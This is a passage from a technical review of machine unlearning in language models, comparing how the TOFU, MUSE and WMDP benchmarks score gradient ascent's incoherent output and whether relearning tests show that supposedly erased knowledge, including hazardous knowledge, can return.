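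A retrained model isn't necessarily safe. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that could still produce a picture of Mickey Mouse when someone entered his name, even though its only training images of him were personal photographs. Likewise, a language model may still write something substantially similar to a book removed from its training data, because reviews, quotations and imitations may remain.

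This assumes the infringement lies in the output. Training also involves copying, and whether that is fair use depends on the facts of each case, including the effect on the market for the original. Bogen and colleagues report that US courts have treated intermediate copies as fair use in the most analogous situations, but they don't address whether a trained model's weights raise separate problems. Other countries have different copyright exceptions. If a court decided that training on the book was itself unlawful, making the model produce gibberish about the book would not repair the violation.

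Liu, who says he is no legal expert, concludes from this uncertainty that approximate unlearning methods are "certainly insufficient and likely unnecessary". The developer doesn't need to unlearn the book if its use is fair, and if a violation does call for unlearning, Liu expects that only exact removal would be enough. Gradient ascent is an approximate method, so on this view it would have little legal role except as one more way to stop a model from reciting text. Developers can also do that with filters, which can return a readable message.

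### Hazardous knowledge

A developer who removes dangerous biological knowledge from a model wants to prevent harm, and no data subject or author has a claim to enforce. One way to express that goal is to compare what a malicious user can do with and without the model. If the model adds nothing to the user's ability, the unlearning has succeeded, whether or not its replies are coherent.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) states a similar condition formally. For any question x and any piece of target knowledge k, the unlearned model must satisfy

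Pr[the reply to x reveals k] ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance, and its capability on everything unrelated to the target knowledge must stay about the same. A model that answers every question about k with "of of of of" satisfies both conditions. The definition applies to target knowledge in general, but it fits this purpose particularly well.

But a user's gain in ability can't be judged from a single reply. Bogen and colleagues stress that harmless-looking output can serve harmful ends, and an attacker may combine a dozen ordinary answers about laboratory equipment into something dangerous. They also note that retraining can remove particular documents but not a general pattern, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model can infer from the chemistry that remains. A retrained model could therefore give a dangerous reply and still match the reference exactly.

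A standard that counts only the attacker's gain also ignores the loss to everyone else. A model could meet it while giving a nurse an invented dose or a laboratory technician a false safety rule, as long as the attacker learned nothing. A more defensible version sets a limit on the attacker's gain and, within that limit, prefers the reply most useful to honest users. Gibberish would then be acceptable only if the developer could not make the model refuse clearly with the same level of protection.

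### Which replies suit which purpose

The same reply can be acceptable for one purpose and harmful for another. The verdicts below are based only on the reply, not on whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Those in the privacy column are for a case involving a real person.

| Reply | Privacy | Copyright | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent output | Disputed: states nothing about the person, but may reveal the deletion | Acceptable: copies no expression, though the quality is poor | Disputed: gives attackers nothing, but fails honest users too |
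| Fabricated answer | Harmful: makes a false claim about a real person | Acceptable, unless it closely imitates the original | Disputed: misleads attackers, but may endanger honest users |
| Refusal | Disputed: singles the person out unless the model treats similar people the same way | Acceptable: copies nothing | Acceptable: withholds the information and is clear to the user |
| Reply of a retrained model | Disputed: shows no influence of the deleted data, but may guess private or false facts | Disputed: may still resemble the work | Disputed: may work out the answer from general science |

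Incoherent output is clearly acceptable only for copyright, where a refusal is also acceptable and more useful. A retrained model's reply is disputed for every purpose, because it could contain almost anything.

### When purposes overlap

The table is hard to apply to a commercial model because the same weights have to meet privacy, copyright and safety demands. A developer could use a different method for each forget set, such as rewinding for personal records and a maximum-error method for dangerous biology. But the requests would arrive one after another, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* concludes that current methods are not ready for that. A checkpoint chosen to match a retrained model on Varrow's biography may no longer match it after the model unlearns the next topic.

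A system with filters can apply different rules more easily, but a filter that suits one purpose may defeat another. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter must recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole retains information about the character. That is tolerable for copyright if the duty concerns output. But a filter that blocks questions about Ilse Varrow would have to store her name on a list of people who asked to be forgotten, and that list is itself sensitive personal data.

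One book can also raise claims that need different replies. Suppose Varrow publishes a memoir that describes her former husband's illness. Her publisher objects when a model recites the memoir, and her former husband wants the model to stop disclosing his diagnosis. A paraphrase might satisfy the publisher, because copyright doesn't protect facts, but it would still expose him. Gibberish would satisfy the publisher too, but if it appeared only in reply to questions about him, it would suggest that he had asked for a deletion. An invented diagnosis would be worse for him than either. The developer needs a reply acceptable to both, perhaps a refusal under a general policy of not discussing the health of private individuals.

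Such a reply won't always exist. Varrow may want the model to keep describing her memoir accurately so that people buy it, while her husband wants it to leave out the book's central events. A developer who knows the purpose of each request can see which interests conflict, but someone still has to decide whose prevails.

Hazardous knowledge raises a different difficulty because the developer can't tell who is asking. A question about how a disease spreads through a hospital ward could come from an infection-control nurse or someone planning an attack. The unlearning has the same purpose in both cases, but the nurse needs an answer.

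The usual approach, listing what to forget, tends to miss dangerous questions that nobody thought of. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead specifies only what the model should retain and uniformly forgets everything else. This removes the need to anticipate every attack, but the model may also lose the ability to answer harmless questions that nobody thought to include. If a nurse asks one of these and gets gibberish, she can't tell whether her question was too close to a dangerous subject or the model is broken. If the model refused and named the restricted subject, she would at least know to look for the answer elsewhere.

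## What gradient-ascent results are scored on

Researchers who publish an unlearning method usually report its benchmark scores and seldom argue about which purpose it should serve. The scoring rules therefore determine whether gibberish helps the method, hurts it or makes no difference. Three benchmarks from 2024 are especially common: TOFU, which uses invented authors; MUSE, which uses news articles and the Harry Potter books; and WMDP, which uses questions about hazardous subjects. In their original form, none of the three penalizes unreadable replies about the forgotten topic. When gradient ascent scores badly on them, it is usually because it damaged the model's answers about everything else or didn't remove enough.

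### TOFU mostly measures probabilities

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They trained Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. A second copy of each model, trained only on the remaining authors, serves as the retrained model.

The benchmark has three ways of scoring a model on a single question. Answer probability is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer, adjusted so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. For a question q and an answer a with |a| tokens, it is

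P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

ROUGE-L scores the word overlap between the recorded answer and the model's own reply. The truth ratio compares false answers with the true one:

R = (average adjusted probability of five false answers) / (adjusted probability of a reworded true answer)

GPT-4 also wrote these answers. A false answer about a historical fiction writer, for example, keeps the sentence pattern but gives her genre as romance. Maini and colleagues reword the true answer because training on the original sentence makes that exact wording more probable.

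Only ROUGE-L requires the model to generate text. For the other two measures, the evaluator gives the model a finished sentence and records the probability the model assigns to it, without checking what the model would write to a user.

Suppose the original model gives an adjusted probability of 0.60 to a reworded sentence that correctly names Bergen as Ilse Varrow's home town, and an average of 0.15 to sentences naming other towns. The truth ratio is then 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. These values and the later ones about her are invented. A model that was never trained on her biography might give the true sentence 0.20 and the false ones an average of 0.18, for a ratio of 0.9, because little in its training favors Bergen.

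Forget quality, TOFU's main measure of success, compares these ratios with those of a retrained model. The evaluator computes R for every question in the forget set with each model, then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two sets of ratios. The test compares the shares of each model's ratios that lie below a value x, finds the largest gap between those shares across all x, and converts that gap, D, into a p-value. Unlearning counts as successful only if the p-value is above 0.05.

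With n questions, a model fails when the gap D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This limit is 0.30 for 40 questions (two authors) and 0.096 for 400 questions (20 authors). A model can therefore pass on the smallest forget set with a mismatch that would clearly fail on the largest.

TOFU compares gradient ascent with a retrained model, but only on how likely each model makes true answers relative to false ones. A model that writes perfect sentences can still fail in several ways. It may retain the answers, so that its ratios stay near 0.25. It may have learned to write "I don't know" while still assigning the true sentence as much more probability than the false ones as before. Or training may have gone too far and made Bergen much less likely than any other town, giving a ratio of 5 where a model with no information would be near 0.9.

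Even a model with nothing to forget can fail. Maini and colleagues compared the model retrained without 20 authors with a base Llama 2 that had never seen any of the 200, and the p-value on the forget set was 0.003. The base model had presumably not picked up the style of TOFU's answers, which the retrained model had learned from the other 180 authors. (Some neighbouring values in the same table look mislabelled, so this one needs some caution.)

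The opposite error matters more for gradient ascent. Suppose it lowers the probability of the true sentence about Varrow to 0.0000010 and that of the false ones to 0.0000009. The ratio is 0.9, the same as the retrained model's, although this model gives every sensible answer a tiny probability and will write something else. Maini and colleagues warn that a model writing gibberish can have the same truth ratios as a retrained one, and some of their gradient-ascent checkpoints came very close to the retrained model on forget quality. Such a model won't always pass, since two tiny probabilities can have any ratio. A true answer at 10⁻⁹ and false ones at 10⁻⁶ give a ratio of 1,000, far from anything a retrained model would produce.

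Their safeguard is a second score, model utility. It is the harmonic mean of answer probability, ROUGE-L and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured separately on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. If eight of these nine numbers are 0.7 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.62 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

In the original experiments the safeguard worked because the gibberish spread beyond the forgotten content. When the models had to forget 10 or 20 authors, utility fell steeply, and some models were writing gibberish on all four sets of questions after only two passes through the forget set. One of them, trained with gradient ascent and a term to protect its other answers, began a reply about an author's plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind" and then repeated the word "running". When the models had to forget only two authors,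 Llama 2's utility looked stable, but no method reached a p-value of 0.05, and training Phi-1.5 for twice as long didn't help. Gradient ascent failed this smallest task because its truth ratios didn't match the retrained model's. On the larger tasks it could match them, but it also badly damaged the model's other answers.

None of the nine numbers in model utility comes from the forget set, though, so the safeguard fails if the gibberish is confined to that set. In *SHRED*, which proposes an unlearning method that needs no retain set, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) re-ran older methods on TOFU. GradDiff reduced the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.000, and its model utility was 0.63, slightly above the retrained model's 0.61. But when asked for a forgotten author's birth date, the GradDiff model repeated a Cyrillic token about sixty times, while the retrained model made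 up a date. The model trained with plain gradient ascent still gave the correct date.

One reply doesn't show how often this happens, but Mekala and colleagues had found the same pattern across a whole forget set. GradDiff kept its utility, but only about 1% of its replies on that set were usable.

### MUSE rewards zero overlap

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has two forget sets of real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and a seven-billion-parameter model has to forget each. Two of the benchmark's six criteria measure how well a model handles larger or repeated deletion requests, and the other four each score a single unlearned model.

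Verbatim memorization, knowledge memorization and utility are all scored on text the model writes. For verbatim memorization, the model continues a forgotten passage from its opening, and the score is the ROUGE-L overlap between its continuation and the real text. For knowledge memorization, the model answers questions about the forgotten text, and the score is the overlap between its answers and the reference answers. Utility is the same question-answering score on the retain set, which contains other news articles or, for the books, pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki.

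The fourth score, privacy leakage, depends on how familiar the model finds existing text. An evaluator takes articles from the forget set and similar held-out articles that the model never saw, and measures how improbable the model finds the least likely words in each. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten article looks less familiar than a randomly chosen held-out one, so 0.5 means that the two groups look alike. The score, as a percentage, is

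(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

A strongly negative value means the forgotten text is still too familiar to the model, and a strongly positive value means it is suspiciously unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%.

These are the results for gradient ascent, alone and with ordinary training on retained text:

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
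|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News: retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| News: gradient ascent with retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Books: original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books: retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Books: gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |

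Lee and colleagues start from the principle that an unlearned model should score about the same as a retrained one on any measure. By that principle, a memorization score of zero is too low, since the retrained model scores 20.8 and 33.1 on the news articles. But they treat lower memorization as always better, and describe methods that score below the retrained model as performing "exceptionally well".

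MUSE therefore rejects plain gradient ascent because of its zero utility on both datasets. The researchers stopped training at the first checkpoint where utility had fallen below the retrained model's. Gradient ascent met that condition at its first checkpoint, after one pass through the forget set. At the batch size in their timing test, one pass through the news articles takes only about a dozen updates.

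The privacy scores have an odd consequence. Gradient ascent's 5.2 on the news articles just misses the accepted range, yet it is the best privacy score of the eight methods on that dataset. The probable reason is that the collapsed model finds all news text wildly improbable, so the forgotten articles don't stand out from the held-out ones. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, which means that a score of 5.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.49, almost a coin toss. (The paper's discussion gives gradient ascent an AUC above 0.7, which doesn't fit the figure in its table.)

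Retain training restored half of the model's utility, but privacy leakage rose to 108.1, or an AUC of about 0.98. The model could handle ordinary news again, while the forgotten articles remained extremely improbable, so an attacker could pick them out almost every time, an example of the Streisand effect. The deletion was better hidden without retain training, even though the model was ruined.

Gradient ascent scored −25.0 on the books, which suggests leftover memory by MUSE's convention but may reflect collapse instead. Lee and colleagues note that forgotten and held-out texts can differ in ways that move even the retrained model's AUC away from 0.5. If that AUC was about 0.64 for the books, a score of −25 corresponds to an AUC of 0.48 for the unlearned model, which is again close to chance.

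### WMDP compares four letters

WMDP has no retrained model. Its target is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing on four-option questions. Li, Pan and colleagues give the model a question and compare the logits of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The letter with the highest logit counts as the model's answer, even if some other token has a far higher logit than all four.

Suppose the letters A, B, C and D have invented logits of 2.1, 4.0, 1.8 and 2.5, and the token "always" has a logit of 9.0. If no other token matters, the model will write "always" about 99% of the time. WMDP still records the answer as B, because B has the highest logit of the four letters, and if B is correct, the model gets full credit. Gibberish therefore doesn't change the accuracy unless training also changes which letter has the highest logit.

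Li, Pan and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, including the gradient-ascent method of Yao and colleagues. They measured the model's accuracy on MMLU and the quality of its replies on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation with a minimum score of 1.

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
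| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| Method of Yao and colleagues | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |

After gradient ascent, the model gave worthless replies in ordinary conversation but still chose the right letter on 59.5% of the biology questions. It failed WMDP because it had forgotten too little and had collapsed in general. Its replies about biology were presumably unreadable as well, but they weren't scored. Li, Pan and colleagues examined text on a hazardous topic only in the two-prompt jailbreak experiment, where they took gibberish as a good sign.

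Gradient ascent can do much better on the same questions. In a later run on Zephyr-7B, Li, Wang and colleagues found that GradDiff lowered accuracy to 27% on biology and 28% on cybersecurity, close to guessing. It also cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58% to 43%. The table includes only multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show whether the model could still write a sentence about viruses or anything else.

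The biology score of 59.5% may also reflect gaps in the training material. Hu and colleagues left WMDP out of their main comparison and checked only its cybersecurity part. They note that the texts WMDP supplies for unlearning do not cover every concept its questions test. Their method, SHRED, lowers the probability of particular words in the forget set, so it cannot directly target a concept that never appears there. Gradient ascent also acts directly on the words of the forget set, so any wrong answer it causes on a question about a missing concept would have to come from its side effects, which can reach much further.

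Li, Pan and colleagues would not regard this as a flaw, because they want methods that remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge from a limited sample of it, and they deliberately keep the test questions out of training for that reason. Their biology texts are the research papers the questions came from, so the gap may be smaller in biology than in cybersecurity, where they collected documents from GitHub. CUT reached 29.3% on biology, so an incomplete forget set can't fully explain gradient ascent's poor result.

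But CUT also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, including introductory material that Li, Pan and colleagues wanted to keep. Because the test questions only loosely match the texts in the forget set, a method that removes exactly what those texts contain will look as if it has failed. If a method damages the entire subject, the model will answer questions wrongly whether or not the texts covered them. The test therefore favours indiscriminate damage within the subject, which is more likely to leave a model unable to discuss that subject at all.

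### One faulty model on all three benchmarks

Li, Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget 20 authors. The model answered a TOFU question by repeating "always" several hundred times, and it scored 0.00 on answer probability, ROUGE-L and the truth ratio. Lower scores on these measures mean more forgetting, so 0.00 is the best possible result.

The last of these zeros is less informative than it seems, because the researchers reported max(0, 1 − R) instead of the truth ratio R, which turns any ratio of 1 or more into zero. A ratio of 1 would be close to a retrained model's, while a ratio of 1,000 would be far from it. TOFU's forget-quality test would give very different results for these two cases, but both would be reported here as zero.

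The table below extends the example to the other benchmarks. One version of the model answers every prompt with "always". The other does so only for forget prompts and is otherwise undamaged. The scores are invented, but they follow from the scoring rules and are close to those of real models.

| Measure | Does it read generated text? | Does it compare with a retrained model? | "Always" on every prompt | "Always" on forget prompts only |
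|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU answer probability, forget set | No | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TOFU ROUGE-L, forget set | Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TOFU truth ratio, forget set | No | Only through forget quality | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TOFU forget quality | No | Yes | 0.30 (pass) | 0.30 (pass) |
| TOFU model utility | Partly, on other topics | No | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| MUSE verbatim memorization | Yes | For reference; lower is better | 0 | 0 |
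| MUSE knowledge memorization | Yes | For reference; lower is better | 0 | 0 |
| MUSE privacy leakage | No | Yes | 5% | 110% |
| MUSE utility | Yes, on other topics | For reference; higher is better | 0 | 55 |
| WMDP biology accuracy | No | No | 25% or 60% | 25% or 60% |
| MT-Bench, reported with WMDP | Yes, on other topics | No | 1.0 | 7.3 |

The model that writes "always" on every prompt fails all three benchmarks because of its replies about other topics. On the forgotten topic, its scores are excellent on TOFU and MUSE. If the benchmarks didn't measure utility, it would look like one of the best unlearned models available.

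When the fault affects only forget prompts, the model passes TOFU as long as its truth ratios stay close to the retrained model's. Its forget quality is good and its utility is normal, and no part of the evaluation shows that it answers 400 questions with the same word. If the truth ratios drifted to 1,000, the model would fail even with exactly the same replies.

On MUSE, this model gets perfect memorization scores and keeps its utility, and only privacy leakage counts against it. The leakage score depends on the low probability the model gives the original articles, not on the word "always" in its output. A model that suppressed the articles just as strongly but wrote fluent, invented answers would also score 110%.

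A model that answers a user's biology questions with "always always always" could get either of two very different results on WMDP. If training has scrambled how the model ranks the four answer letters on hazardous questions, accuracy falls to about 25% and the model counts as a success, with its conversation score intact. If the ranking has survived, accuracy stays near 60% and the model appears to have forgotten almost nothing.

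The benchmarks thus apply each standard from the debate over incoherent output only in part. MUSE's two memorization scores come close to measuring Yao and colleagues' standard, that the unwanted text should not appear. Forget quality and privacy leakage compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, but using only probabilities. The benchmarks require usable answers on every topic except the forgotten one.

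### Scores that check for coherence

Some evaluations from 2025 and 2026 check whether the output is coherent. The most widely shared change to scoring is in OpenUnlearning, a 2025 framework with common implementations of unlearning methods and benchmark scores. When Li, Wang and colleagues used it to score TOFU, the memorization score combined four measures of how well a model can still reproduce or recognise the forgotten answers, with higher values meaning more forgetting. The utility score was the harmonic mean of TOFU's model utility and a fluency score, and the overall result was the harmonic mean of memorization and utility.

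For a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 20 authors, they reported these scores:

| Model | Memorization | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GradDiff | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| RMU | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The fluency term can change the overall score substantially. The model that writes "always" only on forget prompts has a memorization score near 1 and a model utility of 0.62. Without the fluency term, its overall score would be 0.77, well above the retrained model's 0.64. With the term and a hypothetical fluency of 0.05, its utility drops to 0.09 and its overall score to 0.17, about the same as for the original model, which has forgotten nothing.

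A fluency score can detect incoherent output on forgotten content only if it covers replies to forget prompts. Fluency on other topics would add little to what model utility already measures, and a model that responds incoherently to forget prompts would keep its high score.

GradDiff's utility of 0.56 also shows that gradient ascent doesn't always produce gibberish when it has a retain set. Utility is a harmonic mean, so if neither component can exceed 1, a score of 0.56 requires a fluency of at least 0.39. This model must therefore have written a fair amount of readable text on whatever prompts the score covered. The GradDiff models that Mekala and colleagues and Hu and colleagues tested were much worse on forget prompts. Different base models and training settings may explain this, so it is risky to judge the method from a single run.

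The memorization half of the score still has the weakness of MUSE's measures. RMU gets 0.59, slightly better than the retrained model, and a model that gives every sensible answer a probability near zero would get close to 1. The score therefore relies on the fluency term to penalize such a model, which a comparison with the retrained model could have done instead. Li, Wang and colleagues used the fluency term only for TOFU. Their MUSE results contain the original memorization and utility scores, and their WMDP results contain only multiple-choice accuracies.

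They also check coherence outside the benchmark scores. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates replies to forget prompts from 0 to 5 for naturalness, which means how fluent and logical a reply is, whatever it claims. Another rating measures how far the reply departs from the original answer. Rating these separately is sensible because a reply can fail on one and do perfectly on the other, as with both "always always always" and "She mainly writes in English".

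*ReLearn* (2025), *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) also use judges that penalise unreadable replies, which avoids the good scores that perplexity gives to repeated words. The judge in *BLADE* (2026) checks writing quality only on retained material.

Hu and colleagues instead use a rule that doesn't require reading the replies. They flag a forgetting score as a fault if it is less than 30% of the retrained model's, on the grounds that the method has gone too far. In their run on the Harry Potter books, plain gradient ascent had a knowledge score of 0.030. The retrained model scored 0.289, which set the limit at 0.087, so the rule flagged a result that MUSE would count as excellent forgetting. The rule would also flag every zero in MUSE's gradient-ascent rows.

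The rule takes little compute and follows directly from the retrained-model standard, but it doesn't measure coherence. A polite refusal shares few words with the correct answer and could get the same warning as gibberish, while a garbled reply that happened to include a few words of the answer could pass. Hu and colleagues include a fluency score in RWKU, the benchmark about real people, but as one of five parts of general utility, alongside tests of knowledge and reasoning.

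How much weight to give a coherence score is a separate choice, and with a harmonic mean, a low coherence score sharply lowers the overall score. In the OpenUnlearning example, gibberish about 20 authors lowers the model's score as much as losing most of its other knowledge would. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose users may ask about those authors. But a developer who only has to stop a model from reciting a novel, and who replaces unreadable output with a standard message anyway, would reject a suitable model if they relied on this score.

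## Whether incoherence shows that knowledge is gone and damage is contained

The case for accepting gibberish depends on two factual claims that the common benchmarks barely test. *OBLIVIATE* implies that the model no longer has the knowledge, and *BLADE* claims that the damage is limited to the forgotten topic.

### Looking for the knowledge inside the model

Li, Pan and colleagues, who built WMDP, looked for leftover knowledge in the activations of their unlearned models. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from data. If the probe can pick the right answer to a question, the model still has the answer in some form, whatever it writes. The probe did only slightly better than chance on WMDP's questions.

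A low probe score is better evidence that the knowledge is gone than the gibberish itself, because the probe doesn't need the model to write a sentence. It counts against the possibility that the model works out the right answer as usual and then garbles it. But a low score is less informative than a high one would have been, because the knowledge may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't detect, or in weights that the question no longer activates. RMU and CUT also work by changing the activations on hazardous text. If a probe reads the altered layer or any later one, its inputs have been deliberately distorted by the training, and a low score is partly a result of that distortion.

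Later researchers recovered supposedly removed knowledge from models unlearned with methods of this kind, according to *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025).

### Does coherence cost robustness?

If removing knowledge more deeply caused gibberish, a developer who wanted readable replies would have to accept a model that relearns the forgotten content more easily. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) varied a single setting and measured readability and relearning in the same models.

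They started from SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original. To this they added a term that acts on the model's internal representations. It pulls together two versions of the same forget-set question and pushes them away from questions in the retain set. In one form, for a forget example a, its reworded version p and a retain example n, the term is

−2τ log σ((s(a, p) − s(a, n)) / τ)

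where s measures how similar two representations are, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ sets how sharply the term reacts. It gets smaller as a moves closer to p and further from n. The experiment below used a close variant that compares each example with many retain examples at once. A number λ sets how much weight the term has in training.

Tang and Khanna made a three-billion-parameter Llama model forget some of TOFU's invented authors, then collected its replies to all 400 forget questions. A classifier estimated the probability that each reply was clean text rather than gibberish. To measure relearning, they briefly trained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and tracked how much of the forgotten answers' lost probability came back. The last column shows the fraction recovered, averaged over that training, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

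| λ | Probability of clean text | Share of distinct tokens | Overall unlearning score | Recovery through relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimNPO alone) | 0.868 | 0.927 | 0.688 | 0.310 |
| 0.3 | 0.887 | 0.860 | 0.766 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.613 | 0.781 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.380 | 0.785 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.280 | 0.780 | 0.251 |

The model did not refuse at any setting, and its replies became more repetitive as λ rose. The overall score was highest at λ = 1, where much of the text was already poor. Tang and Khanna explain that their forget score rewards any output that doesn't reproduce the old answer, including degenerate text, and they call the metric "blind to output usability".

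At λ = 0.3, the model produced slightly cleaner text than with SimNPO alone and resisted relearning best. Stronger settings produced more gibberish and, if anything, slightly more relearning. If gibberish were a sign of deeper removal, the settings that produced more of it should have resisted relearning better.

But the evidence for the exact ranking is thin, because the relearning column comes from one training run per setting. Three runs at λ = 1 gave values between 0.218 and 0.241, so the differences among the settings with λ above zero could easily be chance. The improvement over SimNPO alone is much larger, and at λ = 1 it appeared in all three runs. The gain in cleanness at λ = 0.3 is also small, and the text was slightly worse than SimNPO's on both measures of repetition. The safest conclusion is that readable output didn't reduce robustness here.

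None of the settings removed the knowledge permanently either. Within 32 training steps, the model unlearned with SimNPO alone had regained 53% of what it had lost. The added term slowed recovery, but by 64 steps the curves with and without it had converged.

Tang and Khanna argue that the gains at λ = 1 are real because they also appear in relearning and in the privacy-leakage score, neither of which incoherent text would improve. This is fairly persuasive for relearning but less so for privacy, since plain gradient ascent got the best privacy score on MUSE's news articles by ruining the model altogether.

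The experiment's results also may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, which models learn very differently. The model learned about the fictional authors in TOFU in one short round of extra training, from a small set of question-answer pairs about people who appear nowhere else. A large model learns virology from an enormous number of overlapping texts, which presumably makes that knowledge much harder to separate from the rest of biology.

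### Erasing concepts the model learned in ordinary training

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased knowledge of eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, gambling and uranium, that a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had learned in their original training. The method, PISCES, breaks vectors in the model's weights into simpler components, finds the ones that promote words related to the concept, and reverses those components in the weights.

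They compared PISCES with RMU, with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model towards a novice's predictions, and with MEMIT, which edits individual facts. For each concept, they asked the model 50 open-ended questions. They then trained it further on text about the concept, leaving out sentences that might contain the answers, and asked the questions again. A model that regains the answers this way probably never lost them completely. All figures below are percentages of the original model's score.

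| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General coherence | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
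| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

After unlearning with RMU, Llama kept 8.3% of its original accuracy on the forgotten content. Relearning restored it to 93%, and with ELM accuracy recovered fully. In preliminary tests, adversarial prompts had almost no effect on RMU, ELM or PISCES, so a developer who tested only the models' replies would have concluded that the erasure was secure.

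Gemma relearned about as little after MEMIT as after PISCES, but MEMIT also cost it half its general coherence. A badly damaged model may be bad at learning anything, so a low relearning score is convincing evidence of unlearning only if the model still works. PISCES is the only method in the table that preserved coherence and also led to markedly less relearning than the others.

The researchers scored coherence on 50 unrelated tasks, such as giving three steps for staying healthy, so the coherence column omits the replies that matter most here, those about the erased concepts. Their published examples suggest that these replies were often much worse. Asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, Gemma after ELM called the question a classic joke and then produced a row of asterisks and quotation marks. After RMU it kept repeating that this was a bit of a riddle. After PISCES it answered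 "Lionel", which is wrong, but in a fluent sentence. Replies after PISCES could also be odd, such as a description of a pool table in answer to a question about a golf course. These are only a few examples, but as in the TOFU experiment, the more readable model was also harder to retrain.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, extended this work to token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. Their method, EMBER, subtracts the part of an embedding that relates to the erased concept, and it can run alongside other methods, including RMU. They tested it on 18 concepts with the same two models. The original models scored 1.95 and 1.96 on coherence, which averages fluency and instruction-following.

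| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after relearning | Open questions | General coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 73.3% | – | 52.3% | 1.95 |
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 7.3% | 1.95 |
| Gemma, RMU with EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 12.0% | 1.95 |
| Llama, original | 84.4% | – | 67.1% | 1.96 |
| Llama, RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 4.2% | 1.95 |
| Llama, RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 8.1% | 1.90 |

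After RMU, Gemma answered only 7% of the open questions correctly, but it still picked the right option 43% of the time when given four choices, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that can't produce an answer may therefore still be able to pick it out from a list of options, and a user who sees only its written replies can't tell.

Even chance-level accuracy on multiple choice proved to be weak evidence that knowledge was gone. After RMU, Llama scored 22.8% on WMDP, which would count as complete forgetting, but relearning brought it back to 70%. With EMBER, the score after relearning was 47%. This extra robustness lowered Llama's coherence by only 0.05 points and did not lower Gemma's, at least on general tasks.

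EMBER, which shares two of its three authors with PISCES, leaves PISCES out of its main results because the method suppresses written answers but does poorly on multiple choice. That weakens the earlier result, since PISCES may leave more of the concept in place than its open-question scores suggest. EMBER didn't test ELM, so ELM's relearning figures come only from the first study. Both studies used models of eight billion parameters or fewer, and their training text came largely from Wikipedia. They don't show whether a much larger model, with more ways to infer a missing fact from the information it retains, would relearn faster.

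### Damage next to the forbidden topic

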